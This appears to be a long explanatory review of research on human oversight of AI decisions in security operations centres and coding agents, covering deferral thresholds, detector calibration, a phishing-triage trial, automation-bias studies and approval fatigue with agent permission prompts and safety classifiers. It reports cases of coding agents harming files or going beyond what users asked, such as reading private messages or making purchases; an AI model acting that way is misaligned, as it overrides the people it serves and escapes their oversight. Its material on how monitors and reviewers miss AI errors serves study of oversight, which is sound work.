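The upper limit falls sharply even with a good reviewer. If an alert has a 50% chance of being an attack, blocking it automatically costs 25 on average. Sending it to a reviewer who misses one attack in ten costs about 61, mostly because the reviewer sometimes lets a real attack through. With the worst reviewer in the table, the system should never defer. An organisation that sets its thresholds as if its analysts were perfect will therefore send them many probable attacks that it should have blocked automatically.

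*From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an imperfect reviewer limits a whole system. It studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI application will read. Fast detectors allowed or blocked the inputs they were most certain about and passed the rest to a reviewer, which was another language model, not a person. To cut missed attacks to 1%, the system had to send more than 91.8% of the 47,611 inputs to review. Even then, it blocked between 41% and 46% of the harmless inputs, because the researchers had set the reviewer to prioritize avoiding missed attacks far more than avoiding false alarms.

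These percentages won't hold for ordinary traffic, since 88% of the test inputs were attacks. With so many attacks, blocking every input without checking it would have cost less than a tenth as much as using the system with its reviewer, at the paper's example costs. But a reviewer with the same weaknesses as the detector is a problem in any setting. *Typed Decision Models* likewise reports that passing cases to a stronger model helps little when that model makes the same mistakes as the first.

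### Chow's rule and learning to defer

Chow's reject rule is the textbook version of this calculation. In its simplest form, every error costs E, a review costs c, and the reviewer is always right. If the system's confidence in its best answer is q, answering costs (1 − q)E on average, so the system should answer when q is at least 1 − c/E and defer otherwise. For example, if an error costs 100 and a review costs 10, the system should defer when its confidence is below 90%. The deferral band for alerts applies the same idea with unequal costs.

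The rule gives the lowest possible average cost if it has the true probabilities and a review is equally useful in every case. But people are better at some cases than others, and the cases they handle well may not be the ones the AI gets wrong.

As another example, suppose a SOC receives 100 suspicious invoices and 100 suspicious programs a day, and its analysts can review only 100 of these 200 items. The AI classifies 80% of the invoices and 70% of the programs correctly. The analysts classify 95% of the invoices correctly, because they can phone the supplier, but only 60% of the programs.

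| Which items go to the analysts | Errors on invoices | Errors on programs | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Programs, where the AI is less confident | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Invoices, where the analysts are better | 5 | 30 | 35 |

Deferring the cases where the AI is least confident is worse here than having no reviewers at all.

Learning to defer is a family of methods that try to find the better split from data. The developers collect past cases with the right answer and what the person decided, and train the system to minimise the average of

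(1 − r) × (AI's error cost) + r × (person's error cost + c)

where r is 1 if the system defers the case and 0 if it doesn't. During training, the system pays for the person's mistakes on every case it hands over, so it learns to defer where the person is likely to do better. When the developers train the classifier at the same time, it can also specialise, because errors on cases it will hand over anyway no longer count against it.

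Learning to defer requires records of how people performed on cases with known answers, but security operations centers (SOCs) often never learn whether a dismissed alert was an attack. The records also go out of date when analysts leave, get tired or face a new kind of attack. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) lists learning to defer among the methods for sorting alerts. Only a small share of the 87 main studies it surveys provide evidence from working SOCs, so the case for using the method there is still mostly theoretical.

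### More deferrals than reviewers

None of these rules limits how many cases the system defers. Kisielewicz and colleagues estimate that one of their better configurations would pass about 60,500 of a web service's ten million daily requests to the next stage. Another AI might handle that many, but at five minutes per request, human analysts would need about 630 eight-hour shifts a day.

Deferring cases to a person stops being safe when alerts arrive faster than people can read them. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) cites a figure of up to 232 incidents a day at large organisations, 51% of which nobody ever resolves. If nobody opens a deferred alert, the effect is the same as dismissing it, or as blocking the item if the system holds it while waiting for review. The system has then decided the case by accident, without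 comparing the consequences of each option.

A better response is to raise the cost assigned to a review. When every analyst is busy, reviewing one alert means not reviewing another, so a review costs more than the 10 for the analyst's time. With a perfect reviewer, raising the cost to 30 shrinks the deferral band from 0.01–0.80 to 0.03–0.40, and at about 48 the band disappears. The organisation can raise the cost until its analysts can handle the number of deferrals.

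This also shows which alerts to keep for review. A review saves the difference between its cost and that of the best automatic decision. In the original example, it saves 15 for an alert with a 50% chance of being an attack, but 37.5 for one with a 5% chance. Analysts who start with the alerts closest to 50% are therefore not starting with the reviews that save the most. At 50% the system can block the item at a lower cost, while at 5% both automatic choices are expensive.

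Many products sort the queue instead of limiting it, so somebody still has to decide what happens to the cases at the bottom. The system that Freitas and colleagues built for Microsoft Defender ranks incidents by urgency, giving more weight to rare warning signs. Experts who checked the ranking judged that 92.8% of the incidents in its top ten places belonged there. Customers also opened the details of alerts somewhat more often than when the queue was sorted by severity, which shows that the ranking drew their attention but not that they made better decisions.

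Another option is to fix the budget in advance, for example by escalating only the most suspicious 0.1% of harmless traffic. But when Kisielewicz and colleagues cut the budget from 5% to 0.1%, a commercial model called Clef escalated only 68% of one family of attacks, down from 98%.

### A simulation with network intrusion data

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, January 2026) simulated what happens when the confidence shown to analysts is out of line with the consequences of their decisions. Its alerts were the records in the test portion of UNSW-NB15, a public set of network records labeled as attacks or harmless traffic. Two standard classifiers, logistic regression and a random forest, scored the alerts. A missed attack carried a penalty of 10 and a false alarm a penalty of 1. If p is the probability that an alert is an attack, escalating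 it has a lower expected penalty than closing it when 10p > 1 − p, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 0.091.

The study compared three rules. The baseline escalated alerts with a raw score of at least 0.5. The "misaligned" rule escalated at 0.7 and was meant to represent analysts who see uncalibrated confidence and act only when it is high. The "aligned" rule used calibrated scores and the 0.091 threshold.

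| Classifier | Rule | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Baseline | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Misaligned | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Aligned | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Baseline | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Misaligned | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Aligned | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

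The aligned rule had a far lower cost with both classifiers. Chowdhury and Tanvir present the harm from misaligned confidence as a general finding, but it appears with only one classifier. With logistic regression, the misaligned rule missed 37% more attacks than the baseline. With the random forest, it missed hardly any more than the baseline and had a slightly lower overall cost.

Each "confidence display" in this experiment was just a threshold, and no person saw one. The results therefore show that a threshold should reflect the costs, but not how analysts would react to a number on a screen. Chowdhury and Tanvir left that question to a future study, planned with 25 graduate students and 15 security practitioners. The aligned rule also changed the calibration and the threshold together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Its safety rule, which escalates alerts with calibrated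 scores between 0.45 and 0.55, never changed a decision because those scores were already above the 0.091 threshold.

The simulation also had no limit on analysts' time, and attacks were common in its data. Ndichu and colleagues mention a real SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to attacks. When attacks are that rare, a rule that escalates this freely could easily produce more false alarms than analysts can review.

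### Confident errors never reach the reviewer

The biggest weakness of deferral is that it relies on the AI's own estimate of its uncertainty. Suppose a missed attack costs 1,000 and a review costs 10. The system estimates a 0.005 probability that an alert is an attack, but the true probability for similar alerts is 0.05. It dismisses the alert because it calculates an expected cost of 5, when the true expected cost is 50. Over 1,000 such alerts, the organisation saves 10,000 on reviews and loses 50,000 to the 50 attacks it misses. Better analysts would not help, because no analyst sees these alerts.

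Unfamiliar attacks can easily produce scores like this. A classifier learns which features separate known attacks from harmless traffic. A new attack may have none of those features, so the classifier groups it with harmless traffic. Recalibration can make this worse. If nearly all past items with middling scores were harmless, recalibration turns a middling score into a confident "harmless", even for a new attack that looked more suspicious than most ordinary traffic.

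Kisielewicz and colleagues demonstrated this by removing one family of attacks at a time from the data they used to train and calibrate their detectors. In one family, path traversal, a request tricks a web server into opening files that should be off limits. A detector called ModernBERT escalated 99.8% of path traversal attacks when it had seen that family in training, but only about 55% when it had not. Across ten training runs without path traversal, the detector gave between 37% and 60% of those attacks a probability below 0.05, depending on the run, on the scale that assumes half of all requests are attacks. All ten versions still caught at least 98.4% of the attacks from familiar families, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

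Statistical guarantees don't solve this either. Kisielewicz and colleagues also tried a rule designed to close no more than 5% of attacks unread. It worked on familiar attack families, but with ModernBERT it closed 65% of the path traversal attacks, because the guarantee covers only attacks that resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Adding a measure of how far a request lies from the training data slightly raised the share that one version escalated, from 81% to 87%. Two commercial general-purpose models, Jev and Clef, escalated at least 97.6% of the attacks in every family. This is encouraging, but their makers have not disclosed the training data, which may have included these well-known attacks.

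An attacker can also create confident errors on purpose, by changing an attack until the detector's score falls below the threshold for dismissal.

The usual calibration figures can hide all this. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, found that one prompt-injection detector had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.062 overall, which looks good, but 0.907 on the attacks alone. The overall figure was low because most inputs were harmless and the detector was right about those. Biswas proves that m confidently missed attacks among N inputs can add at most m/N to the ECE. On Axelsson's office network, with two intrusions among 100,000 events, confidently missing both would raise a detector's ECE by at most 0.00002.

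Recalibrating on examples of the new attack would help, but the organisation first has to discover that the system is missing them. The review queue can't reveal this because it contains only the cases that the system deferred. Instead, people can check a random sample of dismissed alerts. Among 200 alerts with a score of 0.005, a reviewer should find about one attack if the scores are right, but about ten if the true probability is 0.05. This works much less well for rare attacks. If one in 10,000 dismissed alerts belongs to a new kind of attack, a team that checks 100 a day will need 100 days on average to find the first one.

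## How well trained reviewers catch AI errors in security work

Checking a sample of the alerts that an AI has dismissed helps only if the reviewer can recognise a threat that the AI has called harmless. Most experiments on this kind of mistake use laypeople, but two recent ones used people closer to the job. One tested security analysts sorting reported emails, and the other tested officer cadets identifying aircraft. When the analysts could see the AI's verdict, they missed nearly half of the threats it had wrongly cleared. The cadets seldom followed wrong advice, but it is unclear how much of this was due to their training.

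### Microsoft's trial of a phishing agent

Employees at a large company can report hundreds or thousands of suspicious emails a week, most of them harmless. Microsoft sells an AI agent that sorts these reports. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes Microsoft's test of the agent with 167 security analysts from outside the company. About a quarter of them had less than a year's experience, and about a third had more than three years'.

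Each analyst classified 25 emails as malicious or not malicious. The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which expert graders judged 11 to be malicious. For each one, the analyst could open a folder with screenshots, the text of the message, its links and safe copies of any attachments. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and a correctly identified malicious email earned four times as many points as a correctly identified harmless one. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

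- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The "Aware" group (56) saw the agent's verdict on each email and a short explanation. The emails that the agent had called malicious came first.
- The "Blind" group (59) saw the emails in that same order but did not know that an AI had sorted them.

The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono planted errors for reviewers to catch. To make a false negative, Bono took a malicious email, changed the verdict to harmless and attached an explanation that the agent had written for a similar harmless email. A fake Microsoft 365 message, for example, got the explanation for a real one. Every queue contained one false negative, one false positive and 23 correct verdicts, four on malicious emails and 19 on harmless ones. Bono told the Aware group that the agent's malicious verdicts were right about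 80% of the time and its harmless verdicts about 95% of the time, which was true of the queue.

The control group classified the same kinds of email without any verdict, so its error rates show how hard the emails were for analysts working alone.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict: wrong answers | Control group: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious, wrongly | 54% | 48% |
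| Harmless, correctly | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, wrongly | 46% | 17% |

Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the threats it had wrongly cleared, while the control group missed 17%. Each analyst faced only one such email, so these figures represent roughly 26 of 56 people and 9 of 52, but a gap that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.001). When the agent correctly cleared harmless mail, the same willingness to believe its verdict cut false alarms from 35% to 14%.

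Malicious verdicts had much less influence. Neither of the differences in the first two rows is statistically significant, and the Aware group spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group. Bono concludes that the analysts were not accepting the agent's malicious verdicts without checking them. That seems right, since they overturned 46% of the wrong ones, but with one wrongly flagged email per analyst, the trial could easily have missed an effect of 10 or 20 percentage points.

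The agent's explanations may be one reason for the asymmetry. When it flagged an email, it pointed to something an analyst could check, such as a link to a domain that did not belong to the supposed sender. When it cleared an email, it mostly reported finding nothing wrong, which gave the analyst nothing specific to check.

The verdict may not explain the whole gap, because the Aware group also saw the wrongly cleared email late in the queue, after all the flagged ones. The Blind group saw the emails in the same order without the verdicts, so its miss rate would separate the effect of the verdict from that of the order, but Bono reports this rate only for the other two groups.

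The planted errors may also have been easier to catch than the agent's real errors would be. The agent had originally got these emails right, so they probably contained fairly clear signs of an attack. The threats that an agent misses by itself are likely to be subtler, and analysts working alone would probably miss more than 17% of them. A real mistake would also come with an explanation written for that email, which could be more persuasive than a borrowed one.

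Analysts with under a year in the job found 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than their more experienced colleagues. Bono attributes this to junior analysts spending more of their working day on reported phishing, which would make recent practice at the task more useful than seniority.

### Should anyone check what the agent clears?

In Microsoft's product, the agent closes the reports it judges harmless and, according to Microsoft, escalates only the malicious ones to people. Bono calls this the "resolve-benign" protocol. The trial did not run it directly, because the Aware group reviewed all 25 emails. Bono instead estimated its effect by combining the analysts' answers on the flagged emails with the agent's answers on the rest.

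On the original 93 emails, where the agent made no mistakes, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts working alone. Their F1 score rose from 0.53 to 0.93. F1 combines precision, the share of emails called malicious that really are, with recall, the share of malicious emails found. With a weaker agent that finds 80% of threats and is right in 80% of its malicious verdicts, the F1 score was 0.77. With that weaker agent and a queue in which 20% of emails were malicious, analysts found 3.1 times as many malicious emails per minute as they did alone. In both speed estimates, about 83% of the gain came from not having to read the mail that the agent had cleared, and the rest came from its verdicts and explanations.

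These comparisons leave out the agent working alone. On its own, the weaker agent would have an F1 score of 0.80, slightly better than the 0.77 it reached with analysts reviewing its malicious verdicts. The analysts raised precision from 80% to 88%, but they also overruled 12% of the correct malicious verdicts, which lowered recall from 80% to 70%. With the perfect agent, any change they made to a flagged email was a mistake. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern when the AI was better than the person. Analysts in a real SOC might do better because they know their own company, whereas Bono's analysts judged strangers' mail from a folder of files.

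Bono's case for leaving the cleared mail alone is that analysts tend to agree with the agent about it anyway, so showing it to them costs a lot of time and brings "little benefit". An example gives a sense of the size of that benefit. Suppose that employees report 1,000 emails in a week and 118 of them are malicious, the same proportion as in Microsoft's sample. The weaker agent would clear 882 emails, including 24 threats. If the trial's error rates and reading times carried over, checking those 882 emails would have roughly these results:

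| Who checks the cleared emails | Threats found, out of 24 | Harmless emails wrongly called malicious | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Analysts who see the verdict | 13 | 120 | 26 |
| Analysts who do not see the verdict | 20 | 300 | 35 |

(Bono's table labels the reading times as seconds, but they make sense only as minutes.)

Even analysts inclined to agree with the agent would find about half of the threats it missed, so "little benefit" is too strong. The better argument against checking is its cost. At the invented costs used earlier (1,000 for a missed threat, 50 for wrongly blocking something harmless and 10 for a review), checking with the verdict visible would save 13,000 and cost about 14,800, which narrowly supports Microsoft's design. If a missed threat cost 2,000 instead, checking would save 26,000 and be clearly worthwhile. Bono's trial measured how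 often analysts make each kind of mistake but not how much damage a missed phishing email does, and the recommendation depends equally on both.

The time analysts need to find a missed threat also depends on the share of reported emails that are malicious. Microsoft says that in most organisations more than 90% are harmless. The fewer threats among the cleared emails, the more hours an analyst must spend to find each one.

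Bono works for the company that sells the agent, and the conclusion endorses the way the product already worked. Bono reports the 46% figure openly but uses it as a reason not to involve analysts. The figure could equally support having analysts check cleared mail without seeing the agent's verdict. Checking all of it would take a lot of analysts' time, but a random sample of 50 emails a week would take about two hours and, in the example above, would contain one or two threats on average.

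Without an AI, many teams would realistically have no verdict on many of their alerts. Fuchs cites a survey in which two-thirds of SOC teams could not keep up with their alerts. If nobody would otherwise open most of the reports, an agent that catches 80% of the threats is a big improvement, even if nobody checks the reports it clears.

Microsoft has renamed the product the Security Alert Triage Agent and extended it beyond email to alerts about user identities and cloud systems, which the trial did not cover. Analysts can correct the agent's verdicts to help it improve, but Microsoft says this currently works only for email and collaboration alerts. If analysts see only what the agent flags, most of their corrections will concern false alarms, so the agent will get little feedback about the threats it misses.

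### What security teams do with AI

The first analysts to get a language model at work mostly used it to gather and understand evidence, and kept the decision about each alert for themselves. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024 by 45 analysts at eSentire, a company that monitors other firms' systems. Typically, an analyst would paste in a command found on a customer's computer and ask what it did, or ask for help with the wording of a report. Most exchanges ended within three turns.

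The analysts had little choice, because the model had no access to the internet or to eSentire's internal systems, and company policy barred them from giving it confidential data. It could rarely have had enough information to settle an alert. The analysts were also volunteers, and a few of them sent a large share of the queries. Singh and colleagues examined what the analysts asked without assessing whether the answers were right, so the study is a good record of early use but cannot show how often anyone caught a mistake.

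Letting analysts make the final decision also protects less than it seems to. If the model describes a malicious command as routine maintenance, an analyst who decides independently will still base the decision on a false description.

SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), a survey of 444 people in security operations, found that 79% of SOCs used AI or machine learning tools but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. Help Net Security's *The SOC’s visibility gap comes down to staffing* reports that people in the remaining SOCs use AI case by case, with no shared rules for checking it. Two analysts on the same shift may therefore check the same AI output with very different levels of care.

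AI security tools still make many mistakes for reviewers to catch. OODA Loop's *The best defense against AI attacks* summarises another 2026 SANS survey, in which 63% of 536 IT and security professionals reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats. These included false positives, trouble with new threats, and confident answers that turned out to be wrong.

Practitioners describe many ways of dividing security work between people and AI. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, analysed 892 posts from security forums on Reddit, written between December 2022 and September 2025. People most often used language models to support their own investigations. Some had a model propose a verdict for a person to approve, and one team let a model close noisy, low-impact alerts and pass only the outliers to people. Only five posts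 described fully autonomous responses, such as cutting a computer off the network without asking anyone.

Of the 58 posts that gave an opinion on reliability, 55 were negative. Checking the output also takes time, which can cancel out the benefit. One analyst reported that AI had cut the average time to triage an alert from about 45 minutes to less than two. Another said their team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting the AI as dealing with incidents. The two accounts are compatible, because a team that checks everything carefully will save much less time than one that doesn't. Nath and colleagues could not verify who the posters were, and people who discuss AI on Reddit are probably keener on new tools than the average analyst.

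For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Most insisted that a person should verify a language model's output before it takes effect, and some described this as standard practice, but a few admitted that they did not always do it. In almost all the interviews, practitioners rated over-reliance the highest of five risks, which included made-up answers and data leaks.

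Their main worry had also changed. SOC staff have complained about false positives for years, but once an AI filters the alerts, the danger is that it dismisses a real attack and nobody questions the decision. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Bono's trial gives this fear some experimental support, since the verdicts that misled analysts were the ones of "harmless."

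The interviewees said people stop questioning an AI because they are inexperienced, tired or short of time, or because the AI gives a coherent explanation for a wrong answer. They also thought that analysts feel less personally accountable when they share a decision with a machine. One manager described how people skip a review because the tool has been working well, then skip it again, until the AI is making decisions that nobody agreed to hand over. These are practitioners' beliefs about their colleagues and themselves, not measurements. The interviewers had also introduced over-reliance as a risk before asking for ratings.

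Most interviewees thought language models should err on the side of false alarms and leave the final check to a person. But across thousands of alerts, the extra false alarms would add to the workload and tiredness that the same interviewees blamed for careless checking.

They also disagreed about who should use the tools. Many thought junior staff would benefit most, but some argued that only experts can reliably spot the tools' errors. Bainbridge worried about the next generation of operators, and Nath and colleagues see the same problem in SOCs because companies most want to automate the simple alerts that analysts learn from.

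One way around the problem is to use AI to find information and leave the verdict to people. *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, describes six months in which two graduate students worked inside a company's SOC and built an AI assistant with its analysts. The assistant helped the analysts write database queries, find out which machines the company owned and trace the causes of incidents. They adopted it readily because they had shaped it around their existing work. This is evidence that analysts will use such a tool, but not that they notice when it is wrong.

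### West Point cadets and the public

If inexperience makes people easier to mislead, training should help. In a small study, *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) gave 58 non-experts a phishing or network intrusion task and let them consult an older language model. The model improved their results overall, but they tended to accept answers that sounded definite, whether or not the answers were right. Research on military target identification compares people with and without relevant training more directly.

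Horowitz and Kahn (2023) designed the task for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw a picture of an aeroplane and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds without it. In most of the ten rounds, they received a recommendation after answering and could then change their answer. The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and the survey described this source as either extensively tested or still in testing. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

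Horowitz and Kahn scored each participant's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from the AI. This rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge made people overconfident. But the measure counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it shows reliance on the AI rather than automation bias. The estimate for people with the most background also rests on few participants, as only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

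In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave this task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Their sample of the public was 702 participants in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The researchers limited the main comparison to advice from the AI and to the easier rounds, in which people could see all three features and so could check the advice themselves.

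| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice (automation bias), share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch to a right answer on the AI's advice (counted as algorithm aversion), share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, share of rounds with wrong advice, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |

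The third row is the more natural measure of automation bias, because nobody can follow wrong advice in a round where the advice is right. By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. Their rate of algorithm aversion was practically the same as the public's, so the paper's broader claim that cadets are less prone to "cognitive distortion" holds only for automation bias.

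The aversion figures are hard to interpret. The advice was right in about half of the rounds, so a rate of 45% across all rounds means that when the advice was right, people did not switch to the right answer about nine times out of ten. Many of them had presumably given that answer already. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. Ignoring the advice was also reasonable, since it was no better than a coin toss.

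Training may explain why the cadets resisted wrong advice. West Point teaches all its cadets about military technology and about working with AI, and they scored much higher than the public on background in AI. They also rightly relied more on well-tested advisers, changing their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one still in testing. Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference. The comparable members of the public responded about equally to both descriptions of testing.

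But the cadets differed from the public in other ways. They got 77% of practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, so they had better reason to stick to their own answers. They changed their answers less often overall, in 14% of the rounds with advice compared with 23% for the public. West Point selects its students, and all the cadets were at an American institution, while the public sample came from nine countries. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time far more people had used a chatbot and seen it make mistakes.

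The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for sex, age, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI. None of those factors predicted automation bias by itself. This weakens the idea that AI education made the difference, because people with higher scores for AI background should then have made fewer errors. General military training in making decisions under pressure could still be responsible, as could something about the people who apply to West Point. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove the cause. To do that, researchers would have to give the training to randomly chosen cadets and compare them with the rest.

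The two experiments also do not show that cadets are better than security analysts at catching AI errors, because the tasks differed. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, and could check its advice against three visible features. Bono's analysts saw the verdict first and had to search a folder of evidence for something the agent had reported as absent.

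## Why people stop checking when they approve one action after another

The analysts and cadets in these experiments made at most 25 decisions each. A developer supervising an AI coding agent may have to approve dozens or hundreds of actions a day. Almost all of them are harmless, and each request interrupts other work. Many people start approving without reading, which researchers and software companies call approval fatigue. Fatigue is only part of the reason people miss errors, because they also let errors through on the first case they review.

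### How a coding agent asks permission

A coding agent is a language model that can read a software project, edit its files and run commands on the developer's computer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can pause before running a command and show it to the developer, who can allow it, refuse it or tell the agent to stop asking about similar commands. By default, Claude Code originally asked before every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

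Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and that reading a request properly takes 15 seconds. A developer who reads every request would read for more than four hours, on average, per dangerous command. Approving a harmless request unread gives the same result as studying it, only sooner, and this happens hundreds of times in a row.

Reading each request doesn't always help either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains.

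For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% said they approved by default. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster". Most still check some requests, since 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Respondents may well have overstated how careful they are.

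Others switch the requests off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. The developer is then not asked to approve each action. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. Software that learned from them could treat a tired person's clicks as permanent permission.

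### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Anthropic wanted to compare human approval with "auto mode", in which a separate AI classifier decides whether an action may go ahead. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated in a coding study but not that the study was about approvals. They worked in a test environment, and once in each session the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command did no damage.

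They blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's figures for where the two disagreed make it possible to fill in the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5% of those it missed, so having them review everything the classifier allowed would have raised the total caught only from 937 to 943.

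Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, the people who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

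Even the early group missed about 83%, so fatigue during the session can't explain most of the failures. Some testers may have brought the clicking habit from other work. Others may not have recognised the danger, or may have thought that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. A developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read the commands and probably knows better which ones threaten it. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own projects.

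Anthropic also makes both the agent and the classifier, and it used the results to justify making auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers from 14 August. In October it announced that most of its Claude apps would follow. The study doesn't report how many harmless commands each side refused, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, so the high catch rate probably didn't come from blocking indiscriminately.

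That version did less well on real mistakes. In Anthropic's test of 52 cases where an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, it missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

Some evidence also comes from real projects. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions.

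Anthropic still advises developers to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones customers depend on. This advice is sensible if developers make few such changes and know the systems well, but the experiment didn't test reviewers in that position.

### Effort and attitude

Refusing a request usually takes more work than approving it, because the developer may have to explain what was wrong or find another way to do the task. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of that extra work on 2,784 online workers. Each worker checked ten greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The screen attributed the figures to an AI, but the researchers had prepared them and planted the errors. Half of the workers only had to mark wrong figures, while the other half also had to correct them.

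Workers who had to type their corrections made fewer of them. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their accuracy did not fall (68%, compared with 66% for the others). Requiring typed corrections is still a poor choice when missing an error does far more harm than a wrong override, as with most dangerous commands.

A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference, though it was only £0.75. Workers' attitudes to AI mattered more. Those who had been more sceptical of AI in a survey a week earlier caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues had survey answers for fewer than half of the workers, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways. Workers also had only ten figures to check, so they didn't have time to become very tired.

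*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested reviewers without repetition. The researchers asked 1,339 Greek teachers to each review one piece of student work that had been scored 5 out of 10. The score was always wrong by three points, either too harsh (the work deserved 8) or too lenient (it deserved 2). A list marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so the right score was easy to work out. The researchers randomly attributed the given score to a colleague or an AI.

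When the original score was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.4 points from the right score if they thought a colleague had given the original, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues put the gap at 0.3 points, or 22%. When the original score was too lenient, its supposed source made no detectable difference. In the Microsoft trial, too, the AI's verdict misled analysts mainly in one direction.

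The label had less influence than the wrong score. Even when a colleague had supposedly given the harsh score, teachers on average corrected only about half of the three-point error. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers deferred to the harsh AI because they thought it more competent, but teachers in both scenarios rated AI graders as less able than human ones, so the cause is unclear. The teachers most affected included the younger and more technologically confident ones, which suggests that familiarity with technology may not make someone a better reviewer, although some of the differences between groups were uncertain.

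### Asking less often, or asking better questions

If frequent requests cause careless approvals, asking less often should reduce them. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

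One group approved or refused every action and blocked 60% of the seven. In a second group, an AI allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the person, who blocked 54% of the seven. A third group first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They each saw about 11 requests, but the rules and their decisions together blocked only 40% of the seven.

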